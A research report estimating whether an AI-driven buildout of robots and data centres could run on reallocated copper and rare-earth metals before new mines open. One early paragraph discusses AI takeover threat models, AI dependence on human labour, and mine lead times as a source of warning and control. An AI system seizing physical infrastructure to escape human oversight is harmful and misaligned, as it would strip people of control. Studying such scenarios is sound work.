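# Would an AI-driven buildout of robots and data centres need new mines?

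## How metal gets from ore to machine, and why the question matters

Robots, data centres and their power equipment are made largely of metal: steel in frames, aluminium in housings, copper in windings and cables, and small amounts of rarer elements in magnets and chips. If AI systems learn to do most human work, their owners will want a great many of these machines quickly. In this report, "the buildout" means that rapid construction. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery of the deposit to first production, a period called the mine lead time. People who study automated economies disagree about whether the buildout would have to wait for new mines or could run for years on metal that the world already produces, stores or uses.

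In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) considered what happens once robot factories build more robot factories. They thought the number of robots might at first double every year, or every few years. They allowed that raw materials could slow this down but guessed that they would not. They argued that resource shortages had never capped economic growth, because people had used less, switched materials or got better at mining. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the note objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as large demand appeared. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thought converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years. One reply raised a similar objection, that the flow of materials is the usual bottleneck.

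High metal prices need not stop the buildout if the builders can pay them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors in automation to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and notes that mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. The 1% figure shows that expensive metal would be affordable, but not how soon supply would increase. Until it does, any extra metal for one buyer leaves less for others.

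The speed of industrial growth matters for safety as well as economics. Davidson and Hadshar point out that "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure", so faster growth would, other things equal, let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, since people still run the machinery it depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra describes the point at which this dependence ends, when AI systems have their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots and can grow without human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, largely because physical things take longer to scale than software.

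A mine is slow to build, hard to hide and has to be where the ore is. If a robot economy had to wait for new mines, people would get years of warning, and governments could use permits to control the buildout. If the robot economy can outbid other buyers for existing metal, most of that delay disappears, and control shifts to whoever can restrict metal sales. People or machines would still have to run the existing mines. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where a person would still have to be on site if robots could do only 99% of the work.

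### From deposit to scrap

Copper production, for example, starts when geologists find a deposit and estimate how much metal it holds. Reserves are the part that a company could mine profitably today, while resources also include known or inferred deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit. A rise in the copper price can therefore increase reserves even if nobody finds more copper. Profitability also depends on the ore grade, the share of the ore's mass that is copper, because companies must dig and crush more lower-grade ore to get the same amount of metal.

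Most copper mines grind the ore and separate out the copper minerals as a powder called concentrate. A smelter melts the concentrate into impure metal, and a refinery uses an electric current to purify it into plates called cathodes. With some ores, the operator can skip smelting by dissolving the copper in acid and plating it out of the solution. For all metals, this report uses "refining" broadly to mean every step that turns concentrate or scrap into metal pure enough to use.

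Factories then draw the cathodes into wire or roll them into sheet. The offcuts, called new scrap, are usually melted again. The finished cable or motor joins the in-use stock, the metal inside working buildings, grids, vehicles and machines, and may stay there for decades. When the owner discards it, it becomes old scrap. The difference matters when counting metal supply because only old scrap adds to the total available for new products, since new scrap is metal that a factory has already bought.

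"Annual production" can therefore mean several things, including mined and refined output. In 2025 the world's copper mines had a capacity of 28.85 million tonnes and ran at 80.1% of it, according to International Copper Study Group figures in Informist Media's *Global copper market surplus widens to 380,000 tn in 2025*. That implies about 23.1 million tonnes of mined copper. Refined output was 28.54 million tonnes, according to the group's figures in Metalnomist's *Global Refined Copper Surplus Expands as Smelter Output Outpaces Demand* (2026). Scrap supplied nearly 5 million tonnes, most of the difference. A buildout that used 1% of refined copper would use the equivalent of more than 1.2% of mined copper.

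Copper ore also contains traces of other metals, such as tellurium. Tellurium comes mainly from copper and lead processors, who recover it while refining those metals. This makes tellurium a by-product metal and copper and lead its host metals. Nobody opens a copper mine for the tellurium, so a high tellurium price increases supply only a little.

### Flows, stocks and the stage that runs short

Annual production is renewed each year, but buyers can use inventories and the in-use stock only once. Copper in the warehouses of the major metal exchanges reached 933,641 tonnes at the end of January 2026, the highest level since 2003, but this equals only about twelve days of refined production. The in-use stock is far larger, but drawing on it means breaking up existing buildings and equipment. In the growth model of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, doing this for parts speeds the transition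 to an automated economy by a few months at most, partly because people still need what most of those buildings and equipment produce.

The flow of metal can also run short at different stages, and a new mine helps only if the shortage is in mining. For copper, it currently is. Smelters normally earn a fee for treating a miner's concentrate, but the benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026, and spot fees have been negative since 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA attributes this to scarce concentrate and a rapid expansion of Chinese smelting. By 2025, smelters outside China were using less than 70% of their capacity.

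Refined copper was in surplus in the first half of 2026, even though mine output fell 1.1%. Production exceeded consumption by about 98,000 tonnes, according to Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 98kt surplus in H126* (2026). The Copper Study Group expects the surplus to more than triple in 2027, according to Jamasmie's *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) attributes the rise in refined output to new smelters. Additional smelters can compete for scrap and stored concentrate, but they add no ore. A surplus at today's level of demand is therefore weak evidence about whether a buildout that needs several times as much copper would require new mines.

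Rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, have the opposite problem, with more mining than refining planned outside China. Neodymium and praseodymium, the "light" rare earths that matter here (together NdPr), go into NdFeB magnets, the strong neodymium-iron-boron magnets in most compact electric motors. Small additions of the "heavy" dysprosium and terbium help the magnets withstand heat. Separating these elements from one another is the hard part of refining them. The IEA expects that by 2035 announced projects outside China could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year but refine under 40,000, and could turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets. Another mine in Australia or the United States would do little for a robot maker until somebody built the plants to refine its output and make the magnets.

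The binding constraint is the input that runs short first and so sets the speed of the whole buildout. It may be a metal, refining capacity, or something that has little to do with metal supply.

### Getting metal without a new mine

The quickest way to supply metal for robots and data centres is to divert it from other uses, such as cars, houses or washing machines. This happens when the builders of robots and data centres pay more or a government orders it, and it requires no additional mining. Builders can also draw down inventories, but only for as long as the stocks last.

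Old scrap is slower to reuse because recyclers have to collect it, sort it and often refine it again. The IEA puts average recycling rates for the main energy minerals at around 10% today, rising to nearly 20% by 2040 under present policies. Engineers can turn to substitution, redesigning a motor or a cable to use a more plentiful metal or less of the scarce one. Existing mines and plants can also produce more. Copper mines are running at 80% of capacity, so full use would raise output by a quarter, but part of the idle capacity is not readily available. JM Financial Services' *World Copper mine output up 1% in 2025, refined production gains 4.2%* (2026) cites lower grades and accidents at large mines, including Kamoa and Grasberg.

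### How long reallocation lasts

Of these methods reallocation is the easiest to put into a formula. Suppose the buildout takes a share s0 of a metal's annual production at the start, and that its demand doubles every T years, the doubling time. After t years its share is

s(t) = s0 × 2^(t/T).

Let s_max be the largest share it can take from other buyers. Setting s(t) equal to s_max and solving for t gives the time until reallocation runs out:

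**t = T × log2(s_max / s0).**

The logarithm is the number of doublings. If the buildout uses 1% of a hypothetical metal today and could take at most 32%, its share can double five times (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32). With a doubling time of one year, reallocation therefore lasts five years. The table varies the maximum share and the doubling time, and keeps the starting share at 1%.

| Demand doubles every | s_max = 8% | s_max = 16% | s_max = 32% |
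|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 3.5 years | 10.5 years | 14 years | 17.5 years |

Doubling T doubles the answer, while halving s_max removes only one doubling, so a large error about what other buyers will give up matters less than a similar error about growth. The fastest and slowest rows match real trends. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that output of humanoid robots was doubling every 6 months and output of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, every 42 months. They distrust the humanoid figure as a guide to the future because it starts from only about 16,000 machines in 2025.

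In the five-year example, other buyers' share of the metal falls from 99% to 68%, with 16 of those 31 percentage points lost in the final year. Anyone watching metal markets for a warning would see little in the first two years. Inventories would extend the five years only slightly. If the buildout's use rose from 32% to 64% of production over a sixth year, and everything above 32% came out of storage, it would use up a stock equal to 14% of annual production. Exchange stocks of copper at the January 2026 level, about 3% of annual production, would last about six months.

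The same arithmetic applies to mine lead times. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors argued that a three-year construction time does not limit robots to doubling every three years, since each three-year round of building could expand the mines eightfold. That is right but incomplete, because the metal for the first round has to come from somewhere. If the buildout doubles yearly, its demand for metal doubles three times during a three-year wait, so reallocation can cover it if the buildout starts at or below 4% of production and can rise to 32%. Over a ten-year wait demand doubles ten times, and the starting share would have to be about 0.03% to stay within the same 32%.

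s_max can't be looked up, because it depends on how much other buyers will pay before they cut their purchases. Since metals are a small share of product prices, robot makers can easily absorb large increases in metal prices, but so can many other buyers. The IEA estimates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car, so carmakers would go on buying. Copper, however, makes up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so a tripling would add 20–30% and drive buyers away much sooner. Robot makers may still outbid other buyers for copper, since Binder estimates that a $30,000 machine working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Some purchases will continue at nearly any price, including those for the upkeep of the mines and power grids that the buildout itself needs.

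Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoid robots the world could build each year if all existing output of each component went into them. Precision gearboxes set the lowest limit, around 500,000 robots a year. Reaching it would take five doublings from 2025 output, or two and a half years at the current pace. As they note, other users would still need those gearboxes, and if those users kept half the supply, robot production would reach its limit in two years. But gearbox makers can expand much faster than mines can open.

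The formula holds total output constant, but real output grows, which matters more the slower the buildout is. If production rises 4.2% a year, as refined copper did in 2025, the five doublings take 5.3 years instead of five when T is one year, and about 36 years instead of 25 when T is five. The formula also leaves out substitution. A redesign that halves the metal in each machine adds only one doubling time.

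Its last assumption, that the builder can buy from the whole world's supply, is the most likely to fail. A company or country that can reach only a quarter of world production, and can take the same fraction of that as it would have taken of the whole, loses two doublings. In April 2025 China imposed export controls on seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers had to cut or temporarily halt production. A year later dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China.

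## Copper for AI data centres

Data centres already buy copper in bulk, so there are published figures to put into the reallocation formula. The most detailed estimate is in *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), by the research and financial-data company S&P Global. S&P puts data centres' copper demand in 2025 at about 1.1 million tonnes, just under 4% of a world total of about 28 million tonnes that includes metal from old scrap. Most of the study's funders mine or trade copper, among them BHP, Rio Tinto, Freeport-McMoRan and Trafigura. Google, which needs copper for its data centres, also funded it. S&P states that the analysis is independent, but copper miners gain from forecasts of rising demand, and S&P's figures are higher than most others.

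### What a gigawatt of data centre contains

The industry measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. S&P estimates that data centres other than cryptocurrency sites use about 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Nearly all of this copper carries electricity or removes heat. Power arrives at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear routes the power and cuts it off when something fails, and cables and busbars (solid metal bars) carry it to the server racks. Copper pipes and plates help carry the heat away.

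The servers hold 2 to 7 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Switchgear adds 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes, backup power up to 1.4, and the uninterruptible power supplies that bridge the first moments of a power cut up to 0.8. Together these total at most 10 tonnes, so most of the copper must be in the wiring, transformers and cooling equipment.

A good part of this copper is in spare equipment. Most operators install at least one more unit of each essential machine than they need, and some install two of everything. S&P attributes much of the difference between types of site to these spares. Chinese AI training centres, which often duplicate all their power equipment, use 47 tonnes of copper per megawatt, compared with 39 for AI training centres elsewhere. Cryptocurrency miners, who can tolerate outages, use 21. A builder short of copper could therefore use less by accepting more outages.

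Other estimates of copper per megawatt vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* cites a study that estimated 27 tonnes for a Microsoft site in Chicago built in 2009. The equipment maker Schneider Electric has suggested up to 66 tonnes, but that figure covers a longer life that includes refits. Other analysts put traditional data centres at 10 to 15 tonnes and AI centres at 25 to 30, somewhat below S&P's figures.

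At S&P's rate, a one-gigawatt data centre needs 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of copper, or 0.11% to 0.14% of annual world demand. At $12,000 a tonne, that copper costs $360 million to $480 million.

A much larger figure, from a 2025 blog post by the chip maker NVIDIA, was about 2,500 times too high. The post, about a new way of powering servers, said that a one-megawatt rack on the existing design could need 200 kg of copper busbar, and that the rack busbars of a one-gigawatt data centre could need "up to half a million tons". A reader pointed out on NVIDIA's developer forum that a thousand racks at 200 kg each would need only 200 tonnes. Another participant suggested that the writer had meant half a million pounds, or about 227 tonnes. The post now gives the correct figure, 200,000 kg, but NVIDIA's note on later changes mentions only new partners and terminology, not the correction.

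The original figure of half a million tonnes of copper per gigawatt for rack busbars is implausibly high. The world added about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, by S&P's count. At that rate, their busbars alone would have taken 10 million tonnes, more than a third of all the copper the world used that year. The corrected figure of 200 tonnes is well under 1% of the copper in a one-gigawatt site.

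### Yearly demand, with and without the grid

S&P expects data-centre copper demand to rise from 1.1 million tonnes in 2025 to 1.8 million in 2030, stay there until 2035, and reach 2.5 million in 2040. At that average rate, demand doubles in nearly 13 years. The 2040 forecast is uncertain because 1.1 million tonnes of it depend on a "robotics new wave", a second surge of construction that S&P assumes will start in the late 2030s and models on the one that followed ChatGPT. Without it, the 2040 figure would be about 1.4 million tonnes, a little above today's. S&P gives a range of 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes for 2040, depending on how much power shortages limit construction and how quickly robots and AI spread. Its central case assumes that power supply keeps up.

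The 2.5 million tonnes include 0.5 million for solar and wind generation and 0.5 million for power lines, as well as copper at the sites themselves. S&P calculates the power-line figure by giving data centres a share of all grid copper in proportion to the electricity they use. It acknowledges that most large data centres connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which contain more aluminium than copper. The cables that utilities lay specifically for data centres may therefore contain much less than 0.5 million tonnes of copper.

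The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that new data-centre capacity in 2030 will need 512,000 tonnes of copper, or up to 2% of total demand in 2024. S&P's figure for the same year is three and a half times as large, partly because the IEA lists only uses inside the data centre, namely power distribution, data cables and cooling. According to Jardim's *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040* (2026), the consultancy Wood Mackenzie finds that including the grid and the site's own power systems raises metal use to three or four times that of the site alone.

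Scope can't explain the whole gap, even though that ratio happens to match it. Generation and power lines make up 40% of S&P's total for 2040. If their share is similar in 2030, S&P's estimate for the sites themselves is still about 1.1 million tonnes, twice the IEA's. S&P expects about 28 gigawatts of new capacity that year. If the IEA expects roughly the same, its estimate works out at 18 tonnes per megawatt, about half of S&P's. S&P notes that counting spare equipment can push its totals above those of studies that leave it out. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, close to its projection from a year earlier.

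Wood Mackenzie's estimate is lower still. It told Tom's Hardware that data centres would use about 700,000 tonnes of copper in total up to 2030, which is about what S&P's figures imply for the sites built in 2025 alone. It added that new power lines for those sites could take as much as 5 million tonnes more. CRU, another consultancy, put the grid copper directly tied to data centres at about 1.1 million tonnes. Because these grid estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, the second digit of any total is unreliable.

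S&P's high estimate is the stricter test of whether reallocating copper to data centres could avoid the need for new mines, because a larger starting share leaves less room to grow. If the true share today is 2% rather than 4%, data centres' copper use could double one more time before reallocation is no longer enough.

### How long other buyers could make room

Suppose data centres use 4% of the world's copper now and could raise that share to at most 30% by taking copper from other buyers. Growing from 4% to 30% takes log2(30/4), or 2.9, doublings. If their copper use doubles every year, reallocation could meet their growing demand for about three years.

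Copper demand should be projected from the gigawatts of capacity built each year, because the amount of copper depends on the electricity. Computing power grows faster, since each generation of chips does more calculations with the same electricity. By S&P's count, yearly additions of data-centre capacity rose from about 7 gigawatts in 2020 to about 20 in 2025, doubling every 3.3 years. At that pace, the same 2.9 doublings take more than nine years. A copper mine takes 17 years on average from discovery to production, according to S&P, so a deposit found today would not help in time in either case. But companies could finish many of the mines they have already planned in nine years, though not in three.

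After three yearly doublings, the world would be adding about 160 gigawatts of data centres a year, more than the 151 gigawatts that existed in 2025. Builders would probably run short of something other than copper long before then. The IEA found in 2025 that grid bottlenecks put about a fifth of planned data-centre construction at risk of delay, and that some projects faced a ten-year wait for a grid connection. Delivery times for transformers had nearly doubled in two or three years. A new cable factory takes three to four years to build, about as long as the whole period of reallocation.

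Existing cable factories can switch customers much faster. This has already begun on a small scale in the United States, where data centre orders have supported cable makers while house building has been weak, CRU analyst Egest Balla told Tom's Hardware. Balla estimates that data centres make up 4–5% of the world market for insulated wire and cable, and expects their share to reach 9–11% by 2030.

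Some extra copper would arrive during those three years, mainly from mines already operating or under construction. S&P expects total supply, including scrap, to rise from 27.5 million tonnes in 2025 to 31.1 million in 2028. If data centres had doubled their use three times by then, to 8.8 million tonnes, 22.3 million would be left for everyone else. S&P's forecasts imply that these other users would want 29.7 million tonnes in 2028 at today's prices, so they would have to do without a quarter of the copper they wanted.

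Even the 31.1 million tonnes may be optimistic. S&P published its forecast in January 2026, and since then the war in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban have cut supplies of sulphuric acid. More than 15% of the world's mined copper comes from mines that use this acid instead of smelting. The IEA says the supply outlook for the next few years has "worsened considerably", as quoted in *Acid test*, a July 2026 article on the news site Mining.com.

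Robots would also need copper, but for now they use very little. S&P estimates that a humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kg, so the roughly 16,000 built in 2025 contained at most 130 tonnes in total. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much copper as several million humanoids. S&P calculates that if a billion humanoids were at work by 2040, robot makers would need about 1.6 million tonnes of copper that year, still less than its central forecast for data centres.

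### Which buyers would give way first

Copper is a small part of the cost of a data centre. S&P reports that the leading technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, largely in chips and data centres. At $12,000 a tonne, the copper it attributes to data centres worldwide, including their share of the grid, would cost about $13 billion, or 3% of that sum. The true proportion is smaller because other companies also build data centres. S&P also gives a price of $10 billion for an average two-gigawatt site, which would make copper 7–10% of the cost, but that price can hardly include the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, data-centre developers are among the few buyers who cannot easily delay or shrink a project when metal becomes expensive.

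How far the copper price would have to rise depends on everyone else. Economists express this as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity e stays constant, the price that makes other users give up a quarter of their copper is

P = P0 × 0.75^(−1/e),

where P0 is the starting price. The right elasticity for so sudden a shortage is uncertain, so the table tries four values. It starts from $12,000 a tonne and takes copper to be 3.3% of the cost of a data centre.

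| Assumed elasticity | Price rises to | Per tonne | Added cost of a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | $21,000 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | $31,000 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 times | $51,000 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18 times | $213,000 | 55% |

AI companies could afford the copper in the first three rows without much trouble. In the last row, the cost of copper would slow them down, and governments would probably step in before prices rose that high. Other buyers' demand for copper also tends to become more elastic over time, as engineers redesign products and old equipment wears out. A buildout that doubles every year would give those buyers little time to adjust.

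The price movements of 2026 show the direction of the response but were far too small to test the table. London copper began the year at $12,571 a tonne and reached a record of $14,779 on 8 September (Reuters, *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data*, 2026). By 24 November it had fallen to $11,826, a 13-month low (MiningMX, *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand*, 2026). New York copper fell 15.4% in November, its steepest monthly fall since 2011 (Dow Jones, *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620*, 2026).

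AI was only one cause of the price movement. The prospect of American tariffs had drawn large volumes of refined copper into the United States, and MiningMX also lists weak Chinese demand and fear of higher interest rates alongside doubts about how much copper AI would need. It is still notable that these doubts could help to move the price, given that the industry uses only 4% of the metal.

While copper was expensive, some buyers began switching to aluminium. *Aluminum gains ground as high copper prices push substitution across industries* (Huang, 2026) reported in July that the switch had gained momentum among makers of cars, power equipment and household appliances. Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026) found that the record copper price had strengthened the case for switching in a range of sectors. These are largely the industries that S&P had named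 as most likely to switch: air conditioning, transformers, vehicles and construction. In all of them, copper makes up a large part of the cost and competition on price is strong. At the other extreme, S&P expects defence, which uses only about 0.3 million tonnes of copper, to keep buying it at almost any price.

The next table gives S&P's figures for the five largest groups of users in 2025, with the main alternatives and obstacles it lists.

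| User | Million tonnes | What could replace copper | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 7.5 | Aluminium wiring, plastic and steel pipes | Building codes, fire safety |
| Machinery and other | 6.8 | Aluminium wiring and motors | Strength, conductivity, working life |
| Power grids | 4.3 | Aluminium lines, small aluminium transformers | Underground cables, large transformers |
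| Vehicles | 4.0 | Aluminium wiring and heat exchangers | Space for thicker cables |
| Cooling and appliances | 2.3 | Aluminium tubes, wiring and motors | Heavy-duty units, efficiency standards |

For data centres to reach 30% of today's copper, other users would have to release about 7.4 million tonnes a year. Construction, vehicles and appliances together use 13.8 million, so they would have to give up more than half. Power grids could contribute, but the data centres need the grids. A maximum share of 30% therefore looks high for only three years. At 15%, the same three groups would have to release 3.2 million tonnes, or a little under a quarter of what they use, which seems much more plausible. The lower limit allows only one fewer doubling, so with yearly doubling, reallocation could supply the buildout for about two years instead of three.

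### Aluminium, fibre and 800 volts

Aluminium conducts electricity about 60% as well as copper. To carry the same current with the same losses, an aluminium cable needs a cross-section 1.67 times as large, which makes it about 29% thicker. But aluminium is only 30% as dense as copper, so one tonne of aluminium can replace two tonnes of copper.

Aluminium's low weight is an advantage on overhead power lines, where pylons have to hold the cable up and there is plenty of room for a thicker one. Underground, a thicker cable is a drawback, and utilities generally prefer copper. Inside a data centre, thick aluminium cables also take up space in crowded server halls and can block cooling air. Aluminium can also be a fire risk, because it forms an insulating layer of oxide and expands more than copper when it warms up, so a badly made joint can loosen and overheat. Copper also conducts heat better,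 which matters for the cold plates that draw heat out of AI chips. S&P describes copper as "non-negotiable" in densely packed AI halls.

Operators may be more flexible than that. Balla told Tom's Hardware that small and medium-sized data-centre companies were starting to consider aluminium for some parts of their installations, and thought that Google and Meta might follow. S&P also believes that industry as a whole has already made most of the feasible switches away from copper. Its mining sponsors have an interest in that conclusion, and the move to aluminium during 2026 is evidence against it.

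Operators are replacing the short copper data links between racks with optical fibre, which carries more data through a thinner cable. S&P estimates that this could save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. It calls the effect limited, but the saving would be 10% to 17% of the copper in a site that uses 30 to 40 tonnes per megawatt.

Raising the voltage saves copper in the power supply. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, and the thickness of a conductor depends mainly on the current. A one-megawatt rack at 54 volts, the voltage inside today's AI racks, draws about 18,500 amperes. At 800 volts it draws 1,250, so the busbar can be far thinner. Within the rack, this saves at most 200 kg of copper per megawatt, based on NVIDIA's figure.

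The larger saving is in the cables and busways that bring power to the racks, many of which now run on alternating current at 415 volts. NVIDIA calculates that the same conductor can carry 85% more power with direct current at 800 volts, so the same power needs 45% less copper. This saving applies only to that part of the wiring, and servers, cooling equipment and the transformers outside need about as much copper as before.

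Most of the saving is also still to come. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* gives the schedule. The first 800-volt power racks are due in the second half of 2026 and fit into existing buildings without rewiring, so the old copper stays in place. Units that supply a whole row of racks should follow in 2027. Equipment that converts grid power directly to 800 volts for an entire site will come later, in new buildings. More than 80 companies are making products to the new standard.

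If fibre, higher voltage and fewer spares together cut the copper per megawatt by a third, the same copper would supply 1.5 times as many megawatts. By the reallocation formula, that is log2(1.5), or 0.58 of a doubling, which is seven months of growth if demand doubles every year. Savings by other users would free more copper in the early years, because those users still take 96% of it. Replacing 5% of their copper with aluminium would free about 1.4 million tonnes a year, more than S&P's figure for all data centres worldwide in 2025.

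## Rare-earth magnets for humanoid robots

A humanoid robot contains only a few kilograms of copper, but its 2 to 4.5 kg of neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets depend on much scarcer metals. The world's refineries sold about 87,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) in 2024, according to Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That is about one three-hundredth of the copper the world uses in a year. Robot makers have an advantage over data-centre builders because they use almost none of the scarce metal yet, so they can double their output many times before they crowd out other buyers.

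### Why robot joints use NdFeB magnets

In most compact electric motors, current in copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. Stronger magnets give a motor of the same size more torque (turning force). Size and weight matter more in a humanoid than in most machines, because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow, wrist and hand, and the legs have to carry them all. The average humanoid has about 36 motors, according to *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* by Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that follows rare earths and battery metals. Adamas expects the number to grow.

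Engineers compare magnets by their energy product, roughly the magnetic energy a given volume can supply, measured in megagauss-oersteds (MGOe). The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (April 2026) gives 3–5 MGOe for ferrite, the cheap ceramic used in loudspeakers, and 30–45 MGOe for NdFeB magnets with little or no heavy rare earth.

NdFeB magnets lose coercivity, their resistance to being demagnetised, as they warm, and the field from the motor's own coils can then weaken them permanently. Replacing a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium restores the coercivity but makes the magnet somewhat weaker. Terbium raises coercivity about 2.5 times as much as the same mass of dysprosium, so Alden counts each kilogram of it as 2.5 kg of "dysprosium equivalent". Manufacturers mark heat resistance with letters. H-grade magnets work up to 120 °C and SH-grade up to 150 °C, while electric cars typically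 need the more heat-resistant EH and AH grades.

### The metal in one robot

Alden's estimate starts from the published range of 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet per humanoid. Robots near the bottom of the range use small motors with high gear ratios. The motor turns many times for each turn of the joint, and the gears multiply its torque. Chinese humanoids tend to use bigger motors with very little gearing, called quasi-direct drives, and these account for the top of the range.

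Robot makers do not disclose which heat grade of magnet they buy. Alden infers the grade from a line of motors that Kollmorgen designed partly for robot joints. The coils in these motors can reach 155 °C and the magnets stay cooler, so an even mix of H and SH grades seems reasonable.

The composition of each grade comes from a 2022 report by the US Department of Energy. The report also describes grain-boundary diffusion, in which the manufacturer lets dysprosium soak in along the edges of the magnet's crystal grains instead of mixing it through the whole alloy. This often cuts the dysprosium needed by half or more. Alden assumes a cut of exactly half, with NdPr making up the difference.

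| Per kg of magnet | Dysprosium, standard | Dysprosium, halved | NdPr after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| H grade | 28 g | 14 g | 286 g |
| SH grade | 42 g | 21 g | 279 g |
| Even mix | 35 g | 17.5 g | 282.5 g |

Multiplying the last row by 2–4.5 kg of magnet per robot gives 0.57–1.3 kg of NdPr and 35–79 g of dysprosium. The robot counts below assume the midpoint, 3.25 kg of magnet, which contains 0.92 kg of NdPr and 57 g of dysprosium.

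The dysprosium figure is the less certain of the two. It changes by up to 50% if robots need magnets one grade higher or lower. *Heavy Rare Earth Free NdFeB Magnets Not Requiring an Export License* (2025), a grade list from the magnet seller Alliance, includes some H-grade magnets with no heavy rare earths and some SH-grade magnets that are free of them under certain conditions. If robot makers could use such magnets wherever Alden assumes H grade, they would need 40% less dysprosium. The magnets would be somewhat weaker, since the best of the conditional SH magnets has an energy product of 42–44 MGOe, compared with 50–52 for the best ordinary one.

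### From ten million robots to ten billion

The next table applies these figures to different levels of yearly output. The first two rows match forecasts for 2035 by Goldman Sachs and the Bank of America Institute.

| Robots built per year | NdPr needed (tonnes) | Compared with 2024 NdPr supply | Compared with 2024 heavy rare-earth supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 1,300 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 9,200 | 11% | 12% |
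| 28 million | 26,000 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 920,000 | 11 times | 12 times |
| 5 billion | 4.6 million | 53 times | 61 times |

Making ten million robots a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025, would still leave nearly nine-tenths of the world's current refined supply of both metals for other buyers. A billion a year would take more than ten times that supply, so diverting metal from other uses would not be enough.

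The largest published multiples compare the magnets needed for an entire fleet of robots, built over many years, with a single year's supply. Adamas Intelligence calculated that ten billion robots, Elon Musk's projection for 2040, would use 186 times the world's current yearly production of NdFeB magnets. It assumed that factories would build 5 million robots in 2030 and 99% more each year after that. At that growth rate, nearly half of the fleet would be built in the final year, so yearly magnet capacity would have to increase 93-fold. Alden's figures imply a lower multiple for the fleet, about 106 times the 2024 supply of NdPr. In February 2026 the head of Adamas, Ryan Castilloux, also gave S&P Global (2026) a lower figure of "more than 100 times" current magnet production. Adamas meant its calculation to show how implausible ten billion robots by 2040 would be, and its own forecast is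 less than 1% of that number.

If robots lasted ten years, keeping ten billion in service would also mean building a billion replacements a year, although by then the magnets in worn-out robots could supply much of the metal.

### How long 30% of the supply would last

If robot makers could take 30% of NdPr supply from other buyers, they could build about 28 million humanoid robots a year. Reaching that number from about 16,000 in 2025 would take 10.8 doublings, whereas data centres would reach the same share of copper supply in fewer than three. The 2025 figure is uncertain. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 robots, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), and IDC counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. Using either count would change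 the result by less than a third of a doubling.

Humanoid robot shipments rose by nearly 300% year on year in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the full year. From 50,000, annual output could double about nine times before robot makers needed a new mine. They would reach that point in about 2031 if output doubled every six months, or about 2035 if it doubled every year. The IEA puts the average lead time of newly announced rare-earth mining projects at around eight years, so a mine announced now would open at about the time it was needed if output doubled every year, but more than three years late if output doubled every six months.

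Whether other buyers would give up 30% is harder to judge. Robot makers could certainly pay more. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, gives an average 2025 price of $69 per kilogram for NdPr oxide, and *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) gives $239 for dysprosium oxide. At those prices, the rare earths in a humanoid cost about $90, so a tenfold price increase would add around $800, or less than 3% of the price of Binder's $30,000 machine. But carmakers could afford the increase just as easily.

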